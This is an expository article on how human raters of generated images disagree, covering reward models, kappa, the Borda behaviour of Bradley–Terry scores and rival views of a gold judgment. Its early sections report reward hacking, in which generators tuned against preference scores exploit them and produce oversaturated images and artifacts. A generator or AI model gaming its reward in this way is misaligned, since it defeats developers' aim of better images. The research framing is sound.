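# Disagreement among human raters of generated images, and whether their judgment can serve as a single gold standard

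## How people judge generated images, and why a gold judgment is needed

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Many different pictures can fit almost any prompt, and some are better than others. The companies and researchers who build generators want theirs to produce the better ones more often. No formula for "better" exists, so they ask people to judge the pictures.

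Raters usually judge generated images by pairwise comparison, in which they look at two images made from the same prompt and pick the better one. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), a test suite for generators, shows raters the prompt beside two images and has them choose "Image A", "Image B" or "Tie". They judge one quality at a time (the match with the prompt, technical quality or beauty), and for the match they follow a checklist and are told to ignore style. Other studies ask only which image the rater prefers. Terminology varies between papers. Prompt fidelity is how well the image shows what the prompt asked for. Many papers call this "alignment" and use "fidelity" for realism or for freedom from artifacts, which are visible generation errors such as an extra limb, a melted object or garbled lettering.

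### From choices to a tuned generator

Nobody can sit beside a generator and judge every image it makes during training. A reward model does that job instead. It is a model trained on human judgments that gives a prompt and an image a score meant to predict human preference. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn pairwise choices into one score per item. If images A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater picks A is

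$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

A predicted 73% preference for image A could describe two different groups of raters. Every rater might be unsure and pick A about three times in four, or 73% of raters might firmly prefer A while the other 27% just as firmly prefer B.

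Once the developer has a reward model, they use it to score the generator's images, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring kinds of image more likely. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes tuning a generator against two preference models, one of them trained on around five million public votes between images from more than 100 generators. Because preference scores do not explicitly measure whether an image follows the prompt, the developers added separate rewards for requested content, and a penalty for tricks they had seen the generator use to raise its score.

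### Overoptimization and the gold curve

The question of a gold judgment arises because of those tricks. A reward model is an approximation, and tuning a generator hard enough against it pushes the images toward places where the approximation is bad. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tuned a small open generator called Janus-Pro on HPS, a widely used preference score. The score went up, but the pictures became oversaturated and unrealistic. The researchers also found artifacts such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets under every reward they tried.

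The classic measurement of this effect comes from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels and optimized against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

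The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. Write $d$ for the distance travelled from the starting model (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). The gain in gold score then fitted two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

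Here $\alpha$ is the early gain from optimizing, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d=\alpha/\beta$. Beyond that point, the optimized model is worse than the original. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training comparisons also helped. Overoptimization is the stretch beyond the peak, where the proxy score still rises but quality by the gold judgment falls. Without the gold judgment, a developer sees only the rising proxy score and can't tell that quality is falling.

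Why does the gold score fall, and not just level off? Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then wastes some effort on lucky noise, but the gold score still goes up on average, by the fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{gold})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

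of the apparent gain. So noise of this sort cannot produce the fall. They put most of it down to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. If that carries over to images, random slips by raters should make tuning less efficient without wrecking the pictures.

The gold judgment in this experiment was always the same for the same pair. Gao and colleagues name a related omission as their main limitation: any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. In a follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also used a single gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they made the labels random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of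 comparisons and $K$ the permitted divergence, and that this law still holds when the labels are noisy. But the noise varies around a single gold score, so their simulated raters all have the same underlying preferences.

Human raters disagree about generated images. Suppose one viewer dislikes saturated colour and another enjoys it. Their gold curves, which track how much each viewer likes the images as tuning proceeds, peak at different points. Between those peaks, more tuning makes the images worse for the first viewer but better for the second.

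Checking a generator with a reward model it never trained on still leaves the question of which model to treat as the gold standard, because such models can disagree. When Hong and colleagues tuned a generator on HPS, a separate aesthetic score also rose, PickScore (another preference model) showed no steady trend, and measures of whether the right objects were present got worse. The same problem appears in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026), which used a predictor to pick promising starting noise for the generator and compared the resulting images with ordinary ones under four preference models. One of them, ImageReward, gave the ordinary image the higher score more than half the time.

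Preference models can also share a weakness. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images in which people had identified one image as clean and the other as having artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 133. Both models also learned from labels that particular people gave in answer to a particular question, so adding a second reward model doesn't settle whose judgment counts.

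### Agreement rate and kappa

The simplest measure of disagreement is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two raters choose the same image. If ties are not allowed and raters choose at random, the expected rate is 50%. Kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. As an example, two imaginary raters judge ten image pairs, each with one image from an original generator (O) and one from its tuned version (T).

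| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | T | T | T | T | T | T | O | O | O | O |
| Rater 2 | T | T | T | T | T | O | T | T | O | O |
| Same choice? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |

They agree on seven pairs, so the agreement rate is 70%. But Rater 1 chose the tuned image six times and Rater 2 chose it seven times. Two people with those leanings who picked without looking would both land on T with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and both on O with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Chance alone gives 54%, and

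$$\kappa=\frac{0.70-0.54}{1-0.54}\approx 0.35$$

The same 70% agreement can give a lower kappa. If one rater had chosen T eight times and the other nine, and they had still agreed on seven pairs, the agreement expected by chance would have been 74% and kappa about −0.15. Kappa can therefore be low when one generator is plainly better, because both raters pick it nearly every time and the formula attributes most of their agreement to chance. Neither a low kappa nor a high agreement rate is enough to show whether raters share the same taste.

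Cohen's kappa, the version above, handles two raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha for groups in which they don't. All three are interpreted in much the same way. Kraus and Kroll also stress that the meaning of disagreement depends on the task. When people count how often a name occurs in a document, a dissenting answer is a mistake, and the researcher should remove it. When people draw on their own experience and beliefs, there may be no single correct label, and the variation in their answers is information worth keeping. Neither the agreement rate nor kappa distinguishes mistakes from differences in taste. Retest reliability, which measures how often the same person gives the same judgment on seeing the same images again, helps a little,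 since people should repeat a firm preference but often won't repeat a careless click.

### Who did the judging

Four collections of human choices supply much of the evidence on raters of generated images, and they differ in whom they asked:

- ImageReward (the name covers both the data and the reward model) rests on trained contract annotators.
- HPD v2, the data behind version 2 of HPS, comes from 57 contractors.
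- Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, comes from users judging images made for their own prompts.
- Arena, a public leaderboard, collects votes from anyone who cares to take part.

The contractors are third-party raters, who judge images made for another person's prompt. The users of Pick-a-Pic are prompt authors, who wrote the prompt and wanted the image.

Whoever the raters are, the final result often doesn't show their disagreement. For *Alchemist* (2025), a project on training data for image generators, three professional assessors judged each pair of images and the majority decided the result, so a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one.

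Research papers have often failed to report how much their raters disagreed. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 37 papers, mostly from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Twenty of them included human evaluation. Of those, eighteen gave the number of samples, only four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported agreement between annotators. A pilot study by the same team suggests that agreement may have been low. With ordinary five-point labels, crowdworkers reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07 on prompt fidelity and 0.18 on image quality. More specific questions and labels, which for quality meant asking whether the image looked real or AI-generated, raised the figures to 0.26 and 0.39. Those are still low, but the gain came from wording alone, so some of what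 looks like a difference in taste is due to badly worded questions.

Reporting has improved since then, at least in some papers. *TerraVis* (2026), which tests whether images are consistent with how the world works, reports Krippendorff's alphas of 0.686 and 0.513 on two sets of prompts and describes this as high agreement. That is generous for the second figure, which is below 0.667, Krippendorff's customary minimum for tentative conclusions. *KnowVis* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.72, computed before anyone reviewed the discrepancies, and all three annotators gave the same score in 57% of cases. However, its annotators had first passed a test against reference answers, which favours people who already agree with the researchers.

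How much raters appear to agree depends on the statistic used. In the preference study in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators compared 400 pairs of images. When two annotators both chose an image rather than a tie, they chose the same one 83.8% of the time. With ties counted as a third answer, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49. Some researchers now use agreement to choose between ways of asking raters for their judgments, including Corneanu et al. (2025) in *Structured Human Assessment of Text-to-Image Generative Models* and Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*.

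Nobody seems to have repeated the 2023 count for image papers from 2025 and 2026, so it is hard to say how common reporting agreement has become. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Image generation evaluation*, identified 74 papers with user studies for a broad review and concluded that the field still lacks standard, reproducible tools for human evaluation. The nearest count is for long-form text generation. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found that 46% reported agreement between annotators, as did 51% of those known to have used more than one annotator. If image research is similar, the share of papers reporting agreement has risen from almost none to perhaps half.

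### Four views of the gold judgment

Better reporting shows a developer that raters disagree, but not whose judgment to follow. One view takes the average rater as the gold standard and treats departures from the average as noise. Another follows the person who wrote the prompt, since only they know what the image was supposed to be. Others hold that each viewer has their own standard, so the same image can succeed for one person and fail for another. The most restrictive view accepts human judgment as the gold standard only on criteria with a right answer, such as whether the image contains the three cats the prompt asked for.

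## The view that the average rater is the gold standard

A single comparison of two images depends partly on chance. The rater may be tired, skim the prompt, or notice a sixth finger in one picture and miss it in the other. The average-rater view holds that these effects cancel out over many judgments, and that a reward model should learn the general tendency that remains.

Simple arithmetic supports this view. Suppose one of two images is better, and each rater picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of nine raters then picks it 90% of the time, and a majority of 25 picks it 98% of the time. So a developer who wants to know which image is better should pay for more raters rather than look for a wiser one.

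A reward model can learn the average rater's preferences even when only one person has judged each set of images. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) trained HPS v2 on 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by only one contractor. Across thousands of prompts, each contractor's quirks act as noise while the tastes they share recur, so the model learns the shared tastes. Wu and colleagues argue that the model can therefore predict a person's choice better than another person could.

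The average has also been useful in practice. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used its reward model to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open generator. On prompts from real users, raters preferred the tuned generator's images to the original's 58.8% of the time. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely reward models' rankings of whole generators match people's rankings, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Its own model scored 0.94, HPS v2 0.87 and ImageReward 0.77. Comparisons of whole generators suit the average-rater view best, because each one pools so many images that individual mistakes hardly matter.

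### How much the raters agreed

Wu and colleagues built their test set from 400 groups of nine generated images, adding a real photograph to 100 of the groups. Ten annotators ranked every group, which gave 153,000 comparisons. Two annotators picked the same image 78.1% of the time. One annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time, and HPS v2 scored 83.3%.

The step from 78.1% to 85.0% is good evidence for the average-rater view. The averaged ranking predicts what a given annotator will choose better than another annotator's ranking does. (If each annotator's own ranking counted towards the average, the true gain is a little smaller.)

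The model's 83.3% does not show that it has overtaken people, because it should be compared with the human figure of 85.0%, not 78.1%. The 83.3% must measure agreement with the average, because the accuracies Wu and colleagues report for each pair of generators move in steps of a quarter of a percent, which is what one pooled label for each of 400 image pairs would produce. They also chose the training settings by accuracy on this same test set. This inflates the model's score, though probably not by much, since a nearly fourfold range of learning rates gave between 82.9% and 83.3%. Ma and colleagues report 85.4% for HPSv3 on the same test, about the same as one person's 85.0%.

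The overall agreement rate depends heavily on which images the raters compare:

| Sources of the two images | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|
| FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP | 61.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 65.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and real photographs | 65.8% |
| FuseDream and Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE | 93.1% |

Agreement is high when one generator is much worse than the other, as GLIDE was, and low when the two are about equally good. The 78.1% is therefore partly due to the inclusion of several weak generators. A developer who compares this week's version of a generator with last week's is making comparisons like those near the top of the table, where two raters disagree about one time in three.

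A model's low accuracy in predicting human preferences doesn't always come from disagreement among the raters. When one image came from VQGAN+CLIP and the other from Stable Diffusion 1.4, two annotators agreed 81.9% of the time, yet HPS v2, which is meant to stand in for the human average, matched their pooled judgment on only 70.5% of pairs. When VQGAN+CLIP images were paired with FuseDream images instead, it matched on 51.5%, which is close to guessing. VQGAN+CLIP makes a picture by adjusting it step by step until CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, rates it highly. HPS v2 is a retrained CLIP, and its training data included no VQGAN+CLIP images, so it may have inherited some of the weaknesses in CLIP's scoring that this process exploits.

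ImageReward's raters agreed less. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers did so 71.2% of the time. The images came from a public collection of Stable Diffusion output, so the raters were mostly comparing images from similar models. Their 65.3% is almost the same as HPD v2's figure for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The difference between the two datasets' overall agreement rates may therefore come from the images rather than the raters.

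Xu and colleagues also report that a single annotator agreed with the majority of annotators only 53.9% of the time. This figure can't be right as it stands, because people cannot agree with their own majority less often than they agree with each other. Wu and colleagues repeat it in their own comparison, but no conclusion should depend on it.

### Who gets to be an average rater

Both teams chose their raters partly by how well they agreed. Applicants to annotate for ImageReward studied the researchers' instructions and examples, then took a test. Xu and colleagues compared the answers with their own and with those of the annotators as a group, and rejected applicants whose agreement was low. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned those they considered invalid. For the test set, the researchers picked 466 prompts annotated by people who agreed with them more than the other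 annotators did. ImageReward's 65.1% score on that test therefore measures how well it predicts the judgments of people selected twice for agreeing with the researchers.

Wu and colleagues were more lenient. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images, and their scores depended on whether their favourite in each group was among the checkers' top two. Applicants with low scores could still get the job by explaining their choices well. Wu and colleagues hired 61% of applicants, and checkers continued to review at least a tenth of the work.

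The screening for HPSv3's data was stricter. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and the artists agreed 80% of the time. Applicants then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who generally matches the artists on 80% of pairs would pass about 63% of the time. At 70% they would pass only 24% of the time, and at 90% almost always. The test screens out people who click at random, who would pass less than 1% of the time. It also screens out most careful people with slightly unusual taste, and a score out of 20 can't distinguish them from the random clickers.

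After hiring annotators, Ma and colleagues also filtered the images. They had 9 to 19 annotators judge each new pair and trained on it only if confidence in the result was above 95%. In one example from the supplement to *HPSv3* (2025), eight of nine annotators agreed, giving a confidence of 98%. Pairs that divided the annotators more evenly were excluded from the training data. Ma and colleagues report an average convergence of 76.5% for their dataset, against 59.9% for HPD v2, and treat the difference as a sign of better data. Better data may explain some of the difference, but screening raters for agreement raises agreement whether or not it makes the labels more accurate.

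Some screening is necessary because some raters are careless, but it makes "the average rater" the average of a particular group. Of the 57 annotators for HPD v2, 50 were under 35. Wu and colleagues list the possible bias of such a small group as a limitation, and describe its members as ordinary annotators with no special training in art. Written instructions also affect the average, because they specify how to choose when the prettier image follows the prompt less well.

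### The most a reward model could score

Rater disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers image A to image B. Two raters picked at random both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

ImageReward's annotators agreed 65.3% of the time, a rate that very different patterns of disagreement could produce. If every pair of images divided the raters in the same way, the split would be about 78 to 22. But the rate would be about the same if all raters agreed on 31% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, since $0.31+0.69\times 0.5\approx 0.65$.

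The difference affects how accurate the reward model can be. When it is scored against single labels, its most accurate strategy is always to pick the image that most people prefer. In the first world, this is right 77.7% of the time. In the second, it is right on all the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 65.3% of the time overall.

| How the raters split | Agreement of two raters | Best possible accuracy |
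|---|---|---|
| 78 to 22 on every pair | 65.3% | 77.7% |
| 87.5 to 12.5 on half the pairs, 61 to 39 on the other half | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| Unanimous on 31% of pairs, even on the rest | 65.3% | 65.3% |

No other pattern of splits falls outside these limits. Write $s$ for the margin on a pair, meaning the difference between the two shares, so that a 78 to 22 split has $s=0.56$. Two raters agree on that pair with probability $(1+s^2)/2$, and the ideal model is right with probability $(1+s)/2$. Every $s$ lies between 0 and 1, so the average of $s$ is at least the average of $s^2$ and at most its square root. If $a$ is the agreement rate over all pairs, it follows that

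$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

Papers often present the rate at which two humans agree as the ceiling on a model's score. By this reasoning, it is the lowest value that ceiling could have. A model can score higher by predicting the majority's view, because that view predicts a typical member of the majority better than one other rater's view does.

On ImageReward's test set, Ma and colleagues report 65.1% for ImageReward itself, 65.7% for HPS v2, 66.8% for HPSv3 and 67.5% for MPS, another preference model. Two years of better models and more data raised the score by about two points. The raters may have so little in common that almost nothing is left to predict, or there may be ten more points to gain. We can't tell which from the published figures. Xu and colleagues give the 65.3% agreement rate between annotators a margin of 5.6 points, which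 puts the upper limit on a model's score anywhere from 72% to 82%. That rate also comes from different prompts than the test set, and the researchers had picked the test set's annotators for agreement.

For HPD v2, the same formula gives a ceiling between 78.1% and 87.5% against single labels. One annotator scored 85.0% against the averaged ranking, which is within that range. For a firmer answer, researchers need several labels per pair so they can measure directly how raters split. HPD v2 has ten labels per pair in its test set but one in its training set, like most reward-model training data.

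### What a fitted score does with mixed tastes

When raters differ in taste, and don't just make mistakes, there are several averages, and they can rank the same images differently. The discussion so far has treated the average as a single, well-defined quantity.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that a Bradley–Terry score ranks the options by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter places below it.

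The reason is short. Let $\hat u(a)$ be the fitted score of image $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. At the best fit, no small change in any score improves the match with the data, and that condition works out as

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b))}}=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for image $a$ against each of the others, and the right side is the sum of the actual win rates. A higher score always raises the predicted sum, so the image with the higher average win rate must get the higher score.

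The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any image any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly, but the result applies to the usual ways of training them. ImageReward uses the Bradley–Terry loss. HPS v2 and PickScore minimize a divergence between the predicted choice and the recorded one, and the supplement to *HPSv3* shows that this reduces to the same formula, $\log(1+e^{r_{\text{loser}}-r_{\text{winner}}})$.

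Now take three images made from one prompt. A is vivid, B is muted, and C is muted with a clumsy composition.

| Share of viewers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | A | B | C |
| 45% | B | C | A |

A beats both B and C with the same 55% of viewers, so its average win rate is 55%. B gets 45% against A and 100% against C, an average of 72.5%. C gets 45% against A and 0% against B, an average of 22.5%. B ranks first, although most viewers prefer A to B. Solving the equations above with A's score fixed at 0 gives B a score of about 0.53 and C a score of about −0.99. The fitted model then predicts that 63% of viewers prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

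Without C in the data, A wins by 55 to 45. The order flips because of C, which no viewer puts first, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B. In a real dataset, the relative scores of vivid and muted pictures could likewise depend on how many clumsy muted pictures from older generators the dataset happens to include.

The result also depends on when the developer averages the raters' choices, and each of the following procedures could be called training on "the average rater's preference". If the developer first takes a majority vote on each pair and trains on the winners, A ranks first, B second and C third. If they train on individual choices, B comes first. If they keep only pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, as Ma and colleagues did with their new annotations, only the comparison of B with C remains, and the model learns nothing about A.

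A defender of the average could accept B as the answer. B is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of viewers, so B may be the better picture to show to a crowd. That position is reasonable, but it favours inoffensive images, and few developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model know they have made that choice. The defender would also have to explain why the presence of C should affect the choice between A and B.

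Win rates also ignore how strongly people feel, because a rater who barely prefers an image and one who loves it record the same choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, while a minority needs the information badly. Mentioning the grant gives the higher average benefit, but leaving it out gets the higher win rate. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons are collected.

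Siththaranjan and colleagues ran a small simulation in which each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an option at exactly that number. From 0.8 upwards, half the users value it at twice its number and the other half at nothing, so the average value keeps rising smoothly through 0.8. The average win rate, however, works out at about 90% just below that point and about 45% just above it, and the fitted scores followed the win rate. If image raters behave similarly, a picture that half of all viewers love and half reject will score far below a picture that everyone finds quite good.

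Voters can also gain by misreporting their rankings in a Borda count. In the example above, the 55% could claim to rank the images A, C, B. B's average win rate then drops to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but voters on a public leaderboard might if they want a particular generator to win.

Whether this matters depends on why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average value if each image's departures from its average are independent and follow the same distribution for every image, which supports the average-rater view. Slips of attention might meet that condition, but differences in taste don't, because some images divide people and others please nearly everyone. In the datasheet for HPD v2, Wu and colleagues say that in most cases it is hard to tell whether raters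 differ because of noise or because of their standards of beauty. They didn't record who made each choice, so nobody can check whether the same people repeatedly disagreed with the others in the same way.

### Keeping the spread of votes

A natural response is to have the model predict how divided the raters are as well as which image they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution of scores. In the simplest version each option has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the predicted chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

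$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is enough to handle the three images. Give B and C narrow distributions with B slightly ahead, and give A a very wide one with a higher mean. The model then predicts that A beats each rival about 55% of the time and that B almost always beats C, as the viewers said. A has the highest mean, and its large spread warns the developer that the image divides people.

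The method can detect mixed standards without anyone pointing them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to a set of chatbot comparisons in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. The answers explained 0.53 of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone.

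HPSv3 applied a version of this idea to images. It represents each image's score as a distribution with a mean and a spread, and predicts preferences by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' distributions. This improved accuracy over an ordinary ranking loss by 0.1 to 2.2 points on four test sets, most of all on Pick-a-Pic, whose labels come from many different users. Accuracy is a poor test of this feature, though, because it only measures how often the model picks the winner. Ma and colleagues also describe the spread as a way to soften the effect of annotators' uncertainty and errors, so they still treat the average as the truth. They had also removed the pairs that divided annotators from their own new data, which left the model less disagreement to learn from.

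Another approach is to predict the share of votes directly. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to read two answers and state the probability that a rater would prefer the second. When only one vote $y$ is available, recorded as 0 or 1, the model receives a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$ for stating the probability $q$. If 70% of people would vote for the second answer, stating 0.7 gives the highest average reward. The model thus learns the vote share from only one vote per pair, so the method would suit image datasets like HPD v2's training set.

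Training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each worked better than training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, although the total number of votes was the same. For one of the two trained models, the mean squared error in the predicted share was 0.076 with one vote per pair and 0.097 with ten. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence brought the error down to 0.084, so single-vote training had only a modest advantage over this simple fix. The experiment used text, and its training votes came from Google's Gemini model playing randomly chosen personas. It is still unknown whether the method can capture real disagreement about images.

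Some developers instead smooth the labels they train on. If seven of ten raters chose image A, the target becomes 0.7, whereas a majority vote would have made it 1. This keeps information that majority voting throws away, but the Borda result still applies as long as the model gives each image a single score. Training on a target of 0.7 has the same effect, on average, as training on ten separate votes with seven for A, so the model still scores B above A in the example.

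A developer who could predict the votes perfectly would still have to decide how to use them. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest inspecting the divisive cases by hand, or cautiously tuning towards options whose low-end scores are good. Such caution makes sense for a chatbot that might give harmful answers, but it would push an image generator towards pictures that nobody dislikes, and A would lose again because its scores are widely spread.

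### Tuning without a single score

A developer can also skip scores and tune the generator directly on the pairwise vote shares. The aim is then a generator whose images no rival generator's images would beat in a majority vote of the raters. In the example, the generator would learn to produce A, whether or not the data include C.

This approach can handle preferences that no single score could represent. Suppose viewers fall into three equal groups, and the first ranks three images A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of viewers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no image is best. The solution is a generator that produces each image a third of the time, against which no rival can win more than half the comparisons. A generator tuned this way would keep some variety when preferences form a cycle.

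When majority preferences don't form a cycle, the majority's choice wins. In the first example, the generator always produces A, which is the last choice of 45% of the viewers. This avoids the odd influence of C, but the minority does worse than under the Borda count.

### Choosing one taste on purpose

When Krea, a company that makes image-generation tools, released the open model FLUX.1 Krea in 2025, it argued that tuning a model on "global" user preference gives a worse model. In its account, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), one person loves high-fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. Focused labels from either person would make it easy to tune a model that excels at that style, but merging the two sets gives a compromise that is, in Krea's words, "not biased enough to make either party happy."

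Krea objects to pooled judgment only on beauty. It accepts large and varied data for rendering text, anatomy, structure and following the prompt, where it sees an objective truth. It says that LAION Aesthetics, an automatic scorer that many developers use to select training images, is biased towards pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright light. If many developers filter with the same scorer, their generators will drift towards the same look, which users recognize as the "AI look" of waxy skin and shallow focus. But the bias of one automatic scorer doesn't show that averaging people's tastes produces this look, and Krea's fashion-and-drawings case is a thought experiment.

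The outcome does not fit neatly with Krea's argument. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement calls the model "opinionated", but also says that it matches the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests. If so, the deliberately narrow taste did not put the model at a disadvantage with ordinary raters. Perhaps the earlier average was a poor estimate of what people like, or perhaps raters were tired of the usual look. In either case, the evidence that the narrow taste succeeded comes from a wider group of raters, so the model was still judged by average preference, which it was built to reject.

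The company's later work also keeps some averaging. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a final round of preference optimization that used only judgments from in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks. For the reinforcement learning that followed, they chose a Bradley–Terry reward for beauty because it was efficient to run at scale, and added separate rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding artifacts. Within a small group of colleagues with similar taste, the remaining differences are more likely to be mistakes, which a Bradley–Terry score handles well.

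Lee and colleagues found that a reward can narrow the range of images even when the developers want variety. They trained a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed ones, and rewarded it partly for the quality of the resulting images. The model tended to settle on one safe, high-scoring style. They added a reward for differences between images, but variety quickly collapsed when they reduced that reward's weight too far during training.

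A developer who picks one taste avoids the contradictions of averaging several, but has to say whose taste it is, which at Krea is the staff's. A company can defend that as a product decision, much as a magazine defends its art director, and users who dislike the result can switch to another model. But it gives up the main attraction of the average, that no one person decides what counts as a good image.

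## The view that the prompt author is the gold standard

A developer can let one person judge each image without imposing a single taste on everyone, as long as the judge changes from image to image. The natural choice is whoever wrote the prompt. Suppose someone types "an old dog by a window" while thinking of the spaniel they grew up with, and the generator returns a handsome greyhound and a slightly blurry spaniel. Most people might pick the greyhound, but on this view the spaniel is the better image because the prompt's author prefers it.

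Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pick-a-Pic* that developers should learn from the people who wanted the images. In their account, users start with an idea for an image, which may be incomplete, and then write a prompt that may leave out details. Crowd workers see only the prompt, so they don't know what its author intended.

Outside raters sometimes don't even see the user's original prompt. For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts before generating images, partly because contradictory style words could confuse the annotators. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting and named two illustrators, and ChatGPT reduced this to a request for a regal depiction of Isis. Annotators could fairly judge the new images against the rewritten prompt, but their ratings didn't take into account the style the user had asked for.

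Xu and colleagues asked ImageReward's annotators to put themselves in the prompt author's place and choose the images they would prefer to receive, and to flag any prompt whose intent was unclear. Flagging identifies confusing prompts, but a clear prompt can still omit details its author had in mind. For example, someone who writes "an old dog by a window" may be picturing a spaniel.

### How Pick-a-Pic collected authors' choices

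Kirstain and colleagues built a web app and recruited users through social media. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user keeps choosing until they change the prompt. They also tried showing four images and forbidding ties, but two images with ties allowed led to more engagement and better agreement between raters. The version of the dataset they used for their experiments has 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

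They trained PickScore on these choices and tested how well it predicted choices on new prompts. Human experts also judged the test pairs for comparison. A prediction earned one point if it matched the prompt author's answer, half a point if only one of the two was a tie, and zero if they were different images.

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Random baseline | 56.8% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% |
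| CLIP, without retraining | 60.8% |
| ImageReward | 61.1% |
| HPS, first version | 66.7% |
| Human experts | 68.0% |
| PickScore | 70.5% |

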